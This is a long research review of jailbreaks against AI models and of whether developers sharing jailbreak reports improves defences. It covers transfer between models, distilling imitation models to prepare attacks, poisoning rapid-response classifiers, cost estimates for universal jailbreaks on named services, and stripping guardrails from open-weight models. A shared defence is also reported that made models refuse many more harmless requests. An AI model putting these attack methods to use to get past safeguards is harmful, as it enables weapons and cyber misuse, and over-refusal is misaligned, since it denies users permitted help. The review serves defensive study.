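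This doesn't mean that most jailbreaks transfer. The test measures whether the prompts that work on the second model tend to be the ones that were strongest on the first, which could be true even if only a handful worked. The standard for success was also lenient, because one answer in ten scoring at least 0.5 was enough. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* required a prompt to succeed 90% of the time, and few prompts did so on all twelve of its models.

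A similarity score could still help an exchange decide which developers to warn first. Commercial developers are unlikely to share their models' internals with one another, but the models' answers may be enough to calculate a useful score. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers. Models that answered alike tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak, even when the comparison used only harmless prompts.

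*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the published version of the 20-model study, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that put the request into a cipher. Its explanation is that ordinary language draws on representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. If this is right, an exchange has more to gain from reports of persona jailbreaks than from reports of cipher jailbreaks.

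The explanation may not cover every case. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* describes short, machine-generated nonsense strings that are not ordinary language but often work on models they were not built for. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, note that text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept images. They argue that an attack on the input itself can transfer, but an attack on a model's internal representations cannot unless the second model arranges its representations similarly.

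### Making two models more alike

Similar models often come from the same company and share training data, so the same jailbreaks could work on them for reasons other than similarity. Angell and colleagues tested this by deliberately making models more alike. In three pairs of models from different families, they used distillation to train one model (the student) to imitate the answers of the other (the teacher). They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

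In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the two lists of 100 neighbours shared about 59 prompts on average, up from about 44. In all three pairs, the jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher. The teacher hadn't changed, so the student had become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. Jailbreaks developed on the trained student also transferred better than those developed on the original student.

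This is fairly good evidence that similarity itself causes transfer, though it is based on three pairs and one training run for each. It also suggests that shared reports can be useful within a single company. Developers often distil small models from large ones, so a jailbreak reported for a large model is worth testing on the small models distilled from it.

The same result worries Angell and colleagues, because an attacker could prepare jailbreaks on an imitation of a commercial model without sending the real one any harmful requests. They doubt that more safety training can fix this, and recommend classifiers outside the model that developers can upgrade separately.

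### From open models to commercial services

Those outside classifiers are the main reason to be careful with the transfer results. Every model in the 20-model study ran without them, so a jailbreak only had to get past refusal training. Suppose 40% of the jailbreaks that work on one company's model would also get past another company's refusal training, and 10% of those would get past its classifiers. Then only 4% would work on the second company's service. Tests on open models can estimate how many jailbreaks would get past the other model's refusal training, but not how many of those would get past the classifiers.

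The models and attacks are also dated. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that prompts built using two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, once succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude. In a talk recorded by the Bau Lab (2026), Angell said that most models now recognize one simple kind of attack and refuse.

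Transfer tests also tend to understate the risk, because they usually send the second model exactly the same prompt, whereas an attacker whose prompt fails can adjust it. A technique may therefore threaten a model even if every known prompt that uses it fails on that model, and a developer that dismissed those prompts would learn of the threat late.

### Rapid response

People had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that developers focus less on building a model nobody can jailbreak and more on watching for new jailbreaks and learning to block each one from a few examples. Most later work on learning from shared jailbreaks builds on this idea or resembles it.

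Their test covered six strategies, ranging from gradually steering a conversation towards a forbidden subject to writing the request in code. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Meta's Llama Guard 2, a classifier, screened the prompts sent to each model.

The best of the five methods Peng and colleagues tried retrains this classifier. A language model receives one example of a jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes new prompts that use the strategy to ask for other harmful things. They ran this step 1,000 times for each strategy. They trained the classifier on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts, then set its threshold so that the system would refuse no more of the harmless training prompts than before.

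After one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) for new attempts with the same strategy and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) for altered versions. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, about 0.2% of new attempts with the same strategy and 3.2% of altered versions would succeed afterwards.

Averaged over both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it trained with the full set of generated variants. Generating more variants helped more than using a more capable model to write them. Filters that searched for telltale text patterns also cut the success of unaltered strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the strategy changed.

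This is encouraging for an exchange, because a single prompt is a small thing to share. Peng and colleagues did not test whether an example found on one company's model protects another company's model. It probably would in their set-up, since the classifier's input is only the prompt and does not include which model it was meant for.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was small for the retrained classifier, and the researchers suspect this was partly because its harmless training prompts came from the same collection of conversations as the test prompts. The increase may be larger in real services. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5, which targeted a single technique, raised more false alarms on routine coding.

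The experiment also assumes that the defender has seen a successful example of every strategy. In practice, somebody has to notice the attack first, for instance by checking answers after the model has sent them. Sharing makes this assumption easier to meet, because only one developer has to notice. If four developers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a new jailbreak within a week, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them spotted it. They might still all miss a jailbreak that an attacker used sparingly.

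Even an immediate fix comes after the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues say their approach therefore suits misuse where each success does little damage or the attacker needs a long series of answers. If one answer could cause a disaster, a developer can't safely wait for an example.

### Defences that keep learning

Later work mostly studies how to keep a classifier up to date after the first fix. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a classifier on one month of data and found that it gradually stopped working as jailbreaks changed. The change was fairly slow, so retraining the classifier at intervals on its own most confident judgements kept it up to date. This would work badly if a wholly new technique appeared suddenly, which is when a warning from another developer would be most useful. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is designed to handle new techniques without outside help, by treating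 unfamiliar inputs as possible attacks and updating itself.

Several groups have modeled defenses on the immune system. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) built a detector that stores records of a model's internal activity during past attacks and harmless conversations. The detector uses these records to check whether a new prompt more closely resembles the attacks or the harmless conversations. Two AI agents then draft and review a trial answer to confirm the verdict, and the system adds the case to its memory.

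On five older open-weight models and six types of attack, the detector's average score ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the model. It improved over ten rounds of attacks, but stayed flat when the researchers switched off its ability to add new memories. It was weak on requests translated into a language that appears little in models' training data, catching 92% of them on one model but only 19% on two others. It also cost almost four times as much per request as Llama Guard.

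Such a memory would be awkward to share because it consists of one model's internal activity, which has no meaning in a model with a different structure. A developer would have to share the original prompts so that other developers could build their own records.

At least one company already routinely collects examples from outside. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail at Sangfor, a Chinese security firm, whose staff gather new techniques from clients, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. They describe each technique and add at least 30 examples, which AI agents turn into training data. That is many more than the one example in the rapid response experiment, so a working exchange may need to share a small batch of prompts and an explanation.

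*GuardrailAgent* (2026) goes further by working without staff. It searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, chooses among the datasets partly by popularity, and adds summaries of the attacks to its records. If defences like this become common, defenders will get published jailbreaks automatically, and an exchange between developers will matter mainly for unpublished ones.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that a few malicious examples can corrupt a classifier trained by rapid response, because the method generates more training examples from each one it receives, which amplifies the attacker's influence. The classifier may then block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. In an exchange, one planted example could reach every member, so someone has to vet submissions, which takes time that rapid response is supposed to save.

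### Sharing the defence instead

Developers could avoid handling one another's jailbreaks if they shared finished defences. Helm and colleagues tested this with a simple defence that places one example of an attack, followed by a refusal, before every user prompt. For each of 23 models, they picked the best of 220 such examples and then tested it on other models.

Defences transferred less well between models that behaved more differently. A defence from a model by the same provider did no better than one from a randomly chosen model. The defence from the model that behaved most similarly did best, but the size of its advantage depended on how attack success was measured. When measured by a crude check for refusal phrases, it reduced attack success by 33 percentage points, compared with 29 for a defence from the same provider. When measured by an AI judge, the reductions were 22 and 21 points.

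A bigger problem is that these defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. On the 23 models, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 73% to 41% by the crude check, and from 68% to 47% by the AI judge. Where Helm and colleagues compared the two effects on new attacks, the increase in refusals of harmless requests roughly matched the reduction in successful attacks. The defence had mostly made the models refuse more of everything. A shared classifier might do much better, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that a fix tuned on one model will work well on another.

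### Sharing fingerprints

Raw prompts can contain names, account numbers and other private details, and privacy rules may forbid a company to pass them on. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a system from Microsoft that shares a fingerprint of a suspicious prompt instead. It is meant for separate services within one company, such as a consumer chatbot and an office assistant. It makes the fingerprint in four steps:

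1. Software replaces personal details with placeholders.
2. A language model converts the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (768 numbers in the main test).
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0.
4. It flips each of these bits at random with a small probability, so that nobody can be sure of any one of them.

The service then sends the fingerprint to the others, which compare it with fingerprints of their own past prompts by counting the bits that differ. In the main test, the system flipped about 12% of bits. Two separately made fingerprints of the same prompt would then differ in about 161 of 768 bits, while two random strings would differ in about 384. This wide gap leaves room to recognise a reworded attack.

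Gill and colleagues compared their system, BinaryShield, with SimHash, an older method of fingerprinting text. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged matches that are correct with the share of true matches that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. When an attack differed by up to ten words, both methods scored close to 1. When an AI model had paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77.

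The score of 0.94 comes from a test with equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs, whereas a real log would have far more unrelated pairs. The published figures imply that the system wrongly matched about 8% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking one fingerprint against 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce these but miss more paraphrases.

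A second test, closer to real use, mixed the paraphrased attacks with ordinary conversations, up to 100,000 entries in total, and searched for the closest match. The top result was correct 79.2% of the time, and the right entry was among the top five, a list short enough for an analyst to work with, 92.9% of the time. Comparing the full lists of numbers, with no privacy protection, ranked the right entry first 85.3% of the time, so protecting privacy lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. With stronger protection, which flipped 27% of bits, the top result in a log of 50,000 was correct only 44% of the time.

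Gill and colleagues used only English prompts and variants written by an AI model, and warn that the best threshold may differ in other settings. They also did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, which rival companies would want to know before joining. The companies would also all have to use the same model for the second step.

A fingerprint also gives its recipient less information than a prompt does. It represents the meaning of one whole prompt, so a developer can use it to find rewordings of that prompt but may miss the same technique applied to a different request. The developer also cannot use it to generate the variants that rapid response depends on, unless a matching prompt turns up in the developer's own logs. Fingerprints seem better suited to discovering that an attack has already reached several services than to preventing the next attack.

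### When the attacker studies the defence

In the rapid response experiment, the researchers chose the altered jailbreaks in advance, but an adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. All 12 failed, although most had originally been reported to stop almost every attack.

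| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The second row matters most for sharing, because training on a pool of known attacks is what members of an exchange would do. One of these defences let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test but 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who together defeated every defence they faced. In a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every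 time.

These results are weaker evidence against sharing jailbreaks than they first appear. Most of the tests concerned prompt injection. The attackers had large computing budgets and, against the detectors, could see how confident the detector was about each attempt. A commercial service wouldn't normally reveal that, and it could close the attacker's account. Nasr and colleagues say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. They add that detectors are easy to deploy and still stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

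None of the 12 defences learned from the attacks while they were under way. Rapid response is meant to make each successful attack short-lived, on the assumption that attackers will find a way through. Testing it properly would take many rounds in which the attacker adapts and the defender retrains, with a measure of the resources each side uses in every round. If a new jailbreak takes a skilled person two weeks to find and the developers block it everywhere within a day, the defence may be worth having even though every new jailbreak works at first.

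The two sets of results are consistent if they describe different attackers. In the earlier example, sharing stopped 95% of attempts by copyists, 40% by adapters and 5% by expert teams. The 99.6% reduction for unaltered strategies suggests that 95% is reasonable for copyists who try a few times. The adaptive tests suggest that 5% is, if anything, too high for expert teams with plenty of time.

For adapters, the 93.6% reduction applies to single tries, so it is less of an improvement on 40% than it appears. Suppose again that half of all tries succeeded before the fix, so that 3.2% of altered ones succeed after it. An adapter who makes 30 independent tries then has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once, so the fix stops only 38% of such people.

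### What a blocked prompt leaves out

None of these tests of defences let blocked attackers switch to another company's model, so they did not measure displacement. Researchers could measure some of it by giving people a harmless stand-in for a forbidden task and access to several models, patching a jailbreak on one model halfway through, and recording who switches to another.

Even then, the participants would have the wrong motives. Entrants to the contest run by Nasr and colleagues wanted to beat a defence, and most presumably had no use for the model's answer. A fraudster wants the answer and may not care which model gives it, or may decide that writing the message by hand is quicker. Automated attacks reveal little about when a person would give up, because boredom and fear of arrest don't affect them.

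The scores measure harm only loosely. An AI judge can assess whether an answer looks specific and convincing, but not whether somebody could carry it out or could have found the same information in a library. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count an answer as a successful jailbreak just because the model did not refuse. The tests also give every request the same weight. In the rapid response experiment, a classifier that blocked 99 of the 100 test requests would score 99% whether it missed one about identity theft or one about a bomb.

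## Tests of deployed models: how uneven protection is

Most of the transfer experiments used models without outside classifiers, but an attacker usually faces a commercial service with all its safeguards running. Testers have tried the same jailbreaks on several of these services. Some companies' models resisted every jailbreak, while others gave detailed help with weapons after a search costing less than $100.

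### 1,500 jailbreaks against four flagship models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, which also tests models for many developers before release, compared the flagship models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. A complete jailbreak combines one of 23 blocks that carry the harmful request with others that strengthen it, disguise it or follow it up. The blocks allow over 10^8 valid combinations, too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 at random. One experienced tester then assembled another 500 by hand, favouring blocks that tend to work.

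They tried these jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first ran each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. In the remaining domains, they ran it on 24 new requests with the same pass mark and, if it passed, on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it obtained real help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

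| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. The share of combinations that were universal rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert had not tailored them to either model. But the expert did best in the same domains where random search did best, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently and did not find new ones. If so, a developer that fixes what a random search finds should also stop much of what a skilled person can do with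 the same building blocks.

The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. Three automated judges scored every answer, and when people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the judges missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. In biology they missed a third of successes, so at a uniform miss rate even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks counted as universal for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, missed successes may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four flagship models.

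The judges did not check whether answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

### How to price a jailbreak

The cost in the table is what FAR.AI spent on using the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The random search therefore cost about $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278).

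An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and some of the 63 may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. Leaving out a correction for near-copies, the formula is

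cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

If 10% of combinations pass the first check, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. If one combination in 16 is universal, roughly the rate on Grok 4.5, finding one takes 280 attempts on average. At an invented price of 40 cents per attempt, the search costs $112.

Excluding biology, the full method's estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyberattacks were the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5, at $24. Under the full method, they were the most expensive of the four domains with an estimate.

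Neither method gives a figure when the search finds nothing, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound. If three in every 1,000 combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). They can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is lower, and that an attacker would need to try more than 333 combinations on average. They estimate the cost at $14,200 or more.

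This is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers could spend less. If exactly three in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100, at less than a third of the average cost. The true average could also be far higher, or there may be no combination that works. The bound depends on the size of FAR.AI's search, so a search ten times as large that also found nothing would raise it about tenfold, even if the model were unchanged.

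The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they count only the price of using the model. They leave out the cost of losing accounts, which could be high for an attacker who sends a few hundred openly dangerous requests.

### What a score of zero leaves open

FAR.AI deliberately chose a fairly easy test. Timm and colleagues left out automated attacks that adjust to the target's answers, which cost more but can work better against the strongest models. Davies and others published one such attack in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that obtained help with cyberattacks, so FAR.AI's search missed a universal jailbreak for at least one of the two models that scored zero.

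A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards if no known or easily discovered combination of the building blocks reliably gets dangerous help from it. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already know how to stop, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The standard is useful because attackers can choose the least protected model. For someone willing to use any of the four, a universal jailbreak costs $58 on average, the lowest price in the table. If SpaceXAI brought Grok 4.5 up to the level of the two strongest models, that price would rise to $278. If Google then did the same with its model, the price would rise above $14,000. Further work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol alone would leave the price at $58.

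### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures protection by how long its own staff take to find a universal jailbreak. In the December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find one for the first model, because a public attack they already knew worked on it. They needed more than seven hours for the second, roughly forty times as long. Defences may have improved by more than that, since Davies said the team's methods had improved whenever defences did.

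Protection also varied within a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological weapons but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took around five hours and others around thirty minutes. Davies called time a rough measure, and most attackers have less practice than the testers, who have done this for two years. But unlike the leaderboard's cost estimates, these times include attacks that the testers invented or adapted during testing.

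### Is the gap one of information or of investment?

Sharing jailbreaks gives developers information, so it will help those with weaker protection only to the extent that their protection is weak because they lack information. Two of Timm and colleagues' findings are relevant here.

The testers adapted the public prompts they collected because they expected developers to have patched exact prompts that had circulated widely. The ideas behind those prompts still worked in new wording. The testers did not try the original prompts for comparison, and not every developer patches exact prompts. When FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the spring of 2026, a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. But if Google and SpaceXAI had already patched the exact prompts, as the testers expected, an exchange that passed on those prompts would have done little to protect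 Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5.

They also found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers had publicly described a defence and were already using it. Some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Google and SpaceXAI could therefore have learned most of what they needed without a confidential exchange.

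This points to investment, as does the history of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic introduced its layered classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July, so both had spent about a year improving them before FAR.AI's test. Making a model more capable seems to help much less. In a competition that the UK institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A developer that can protect one domain presumably knows how to protect another, so ignorance does not easily explain the gap between five hours and ten minutes on a single model. SpaceXAI's models show a similar pattern. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

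Google DeepMind had also joined the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement more than a year before the test. That did not prevent the weaknesses in Gemini 3.1 Pro, though nobody outside the Forum knows how much information its members had shared with one another.

Google doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, in a statement quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because they think a few examples can be enough. Both could be right if a developer needs years to build a good classifier but only days to update it. A shared jailbreak would then be very useful to a company that already has the classifier, but of little use to one that doesn't.

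Shared information could still reduce the investment needed. A developer that reads the same forums as everyone else does not know which of the 10^8 combinations get past its own safeguards, and it needs many examples to train a classifier. Timm and colleagues note that their software could generate millions of them. Sharing collections of that size, along with advice on keeping false alarms low, would probably help the weaker developers more than sharing individual prompts.

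FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its findings before publication. If later Grok and Gemini models still fail on the same combinations, their developers will no longer be able to cite a lack of information as the reason.

### Newer models, and other ways of testing

FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them. Other groups have already tested several new models, and their results suggest a smaller gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attack, of one or more messages, breaks a model's safeguards.

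| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need 12 tries for an even chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is fourfold, compared with more than a hundredfold in the costs FAR.AI reported. Google may have narrowed the gap by improving its safeguards, but the two measures are also very different. FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests, and such a threshold magnifies small differences in success rate. A jailbreak that works on 80% of requests has roughly a nine in ten chance of reaching the threshold, while one that works on 65% has about a one in twenty chance.

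SpaceXAI's models may have improved as well. The security vendor F5 ranks Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. F5 uses its own tests, so its ranking does not show that Grok 4.7 would resist the combinations that broke Grok 4.5.

A model's measured protection depends heavily on the test. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared 15 models and found attack success rates of 2–65% when the attacker sent one message and 8–88% with several. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 3% to 25%, while three Amazon models were harder to break with several messages than with one. Turning on the setting that makes Grok 4.1 Fast reason before answering lowered its rate over several messages by 45 percentage points. A company that builds a product on such a model could remove much of the model's protection by turning that setting off, perhaps without knowing it.

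Success rates vary widely among both attackers and models. According to Gray Swan, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in its public competitions broke a model at least once, and together they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 each. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards had stopped about three quarters of the people who tried, even though the rest had broken through repeatedly. In the competition held in November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% on the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

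### One jailbreak and 23 models

These tests compare developers at one point in time. Finding out whether reporting a jailbreak changes anything requires following the same jailbreak across successive models, as Barton-Cooper has done.

Barton-Cooper came across a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while building a tool for research on detecting misbehaving AI agents. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of the four leading models took about three days. Every component was already public. Another person later published a similar jailbreak, developed independently, so attackers could plausibly have found it too. Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak in September, through whatever official and informal channels existed, and has not published the prompt.

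The later test covered 23 models from seven developers, with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An answer counted as a success only if an AI judge gave it full marks. The table shows an earlier and a later model from each of six developers, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The seventh, Z.ai, had only one model in the test.

| Developer | Earlier model | Success rate | Later model | Success rate |
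|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17% | Grok 4.5 | 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | Kimi K3 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

Barton-Cooper tried to warn every affected developer about the same jailbreak, but only some later released models that resist it, which makes this a rough natural experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro was especially weak on cyberattacks, where the jailbreak worked on 26 of 29 requests. The single success against Muse Spark 1.1 was probably a refusal that the judge misread.

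### Why the reports cannot take all the credit

Much of Anthropic's fall from 100% to 0% would probably have happened without the report. Anthropic introduced its layered classifiers four months before Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates them. Improvement alone therefore doesn't show that a developer acted on the report.

SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper had found Grok 4 one of the easiest models to break in the autumn of 2025, but in the later test the jailbreak worked on it only 11% of the time. Grok 4 was already on the market, so SpaceXAI must have changed something after its release. Outsiders can't tell whether staff read the report and fixed the flaw or were strengthening their safeguards anyway. The second explanation is plausible because the visible reasoning of newer Grok models often included a mention of a biological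 risk just before a refusal.

Changes other than a fix can have effects just as large. On Kimi K2.5, switching on reasoning cut the jailbreak's success rate from 99% to 24% without any fix. Safeguards can also change between releases. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular re-testing of models with 542 biology prompts, motivated by the discovery that the same model can respond differently to identical prompts on different days. Most models changed little between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Someone who had reported a jailbreak around then might have mistaken an unrelated change for a response to their report.

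A fix for one jailbreak may not protect against others. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak obtained a single, partly complete answer from Grok 4.5 in two runs of 179 requests. FAR.AI's expert, using combinations of similarly well-known ideas, found 385 universal jailbreaks for the same model. So Grok 4.5 resists a jailbreak that somebody may have reported, but has little resistance to many others. This would make sense if SpaceXAI had blocked one narrow class of prompts, but its safeguards may just happen to catch something particular to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak.

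A test before release shows a clearer link between a report and a fix. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when OpenAI had switched off its external classifiers. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After SecureBio's report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set. The report very likely caused the change, since OpenAI had invited the test and the same testers checked the result. But the weakness was a lack of refusals, not a jailbreak, the full service had refused these requests all along, and only one company was involved.

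A stronger study of sharing would record when each developer received a jailbreak, then test the same version of each model every day with the original prompt and with variants that no developer had received. If the jailbreak began to work less often on each model soon after its developer received it, sharing would be the likely cause. If success fell for the original prompt but not for the variants, developers would be blocking that specific prompt rather than the technique behind it.

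### The models that no fix can fully reach

Attackers can also turn to open-weight models, which are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. Davies saw much less progress in protecting open-weight models, because an attacker who has a model's parameters can remove its guardrails altogether.

FAR.AI's own methods show how accessible these models are. Its researchers needed hundreds of realistic harmful requests and examples of what a harmful answer would contain. They got much of this material from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used other open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models frequently refused. In a separate FAR.AI test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain.

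Some newer open-weight models resist known jailbreaks better. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on 13% of requests to GLM-5.2, and on none to Kimi K3 when the model reasoned before answering. This resistance helps against people who paste in a prompt and give up if it fails, but much less against anyone who can retrain a downloaded copy or find someone who has.

A shared fix can still reach part of this market. Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies could run classifiers trained on shared jailbreaks. An attacker would then have to find a host without classifiers or rent hardware to run a private copy. That takes some money and skill, which probably deters copyists more than expert teams. The drawback for defenders is that no developer can monitor an attacker who moves to a private copy.

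How much the remainder matters depends on how useful the best open-weight model is to an attacker. If fixes to commercial models drove every attacker to an open-weight model that gave 60% as much help, harm might fall by about 40%. The fixes would also only delay attackers' access to today's level of help, by about nine months if open-weight models took that long to match today's best commercial ones. That might be long enough for software companies to repair the flaws a new model can find, but people defending against biological weapons would probably need much longer.

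## What is known about real attackers

The evidence on what blocked attackers do comes from surveys, underground forums, interviews, court cases and AI developers' published reports on accounts they have banned.

### Who keeps the record

A developer can read everything a user typed before a ban, but it can't tell whether that person then gave up, opened another account or went to a competitor. It also sees only the people it catches. Suppose a developer catches half of 1,000 people who paste in known jailbreaks, but only two of 20 skilled attackers. Skilled attackers would then make up 0.4% of the people it caught and 2% of all attackers.

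Developers also choose which cases to publish. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend, and that outsiders can rarely check the data. An AI developer may instead have an incentive to play down misuse when its safeguards performed badly.

Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 threads related to AI from criminals' forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025. Two of the researchers read and classified about 3,200 of them. The team later added threads up to July 2026. Forums have their own bias, since people who make good money from a method have little reason to post about it. The study also leaves out organised crime groups and governments.

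### Curious users

Most people who jailbreak a chatbot are probably not criminals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed roughly 900 regular chatbot users, and about a quarter said they had jailbroken one. The jailbreakers gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and looking for specific information. People who knew more about chatbots were more likely to have jailbroken one.

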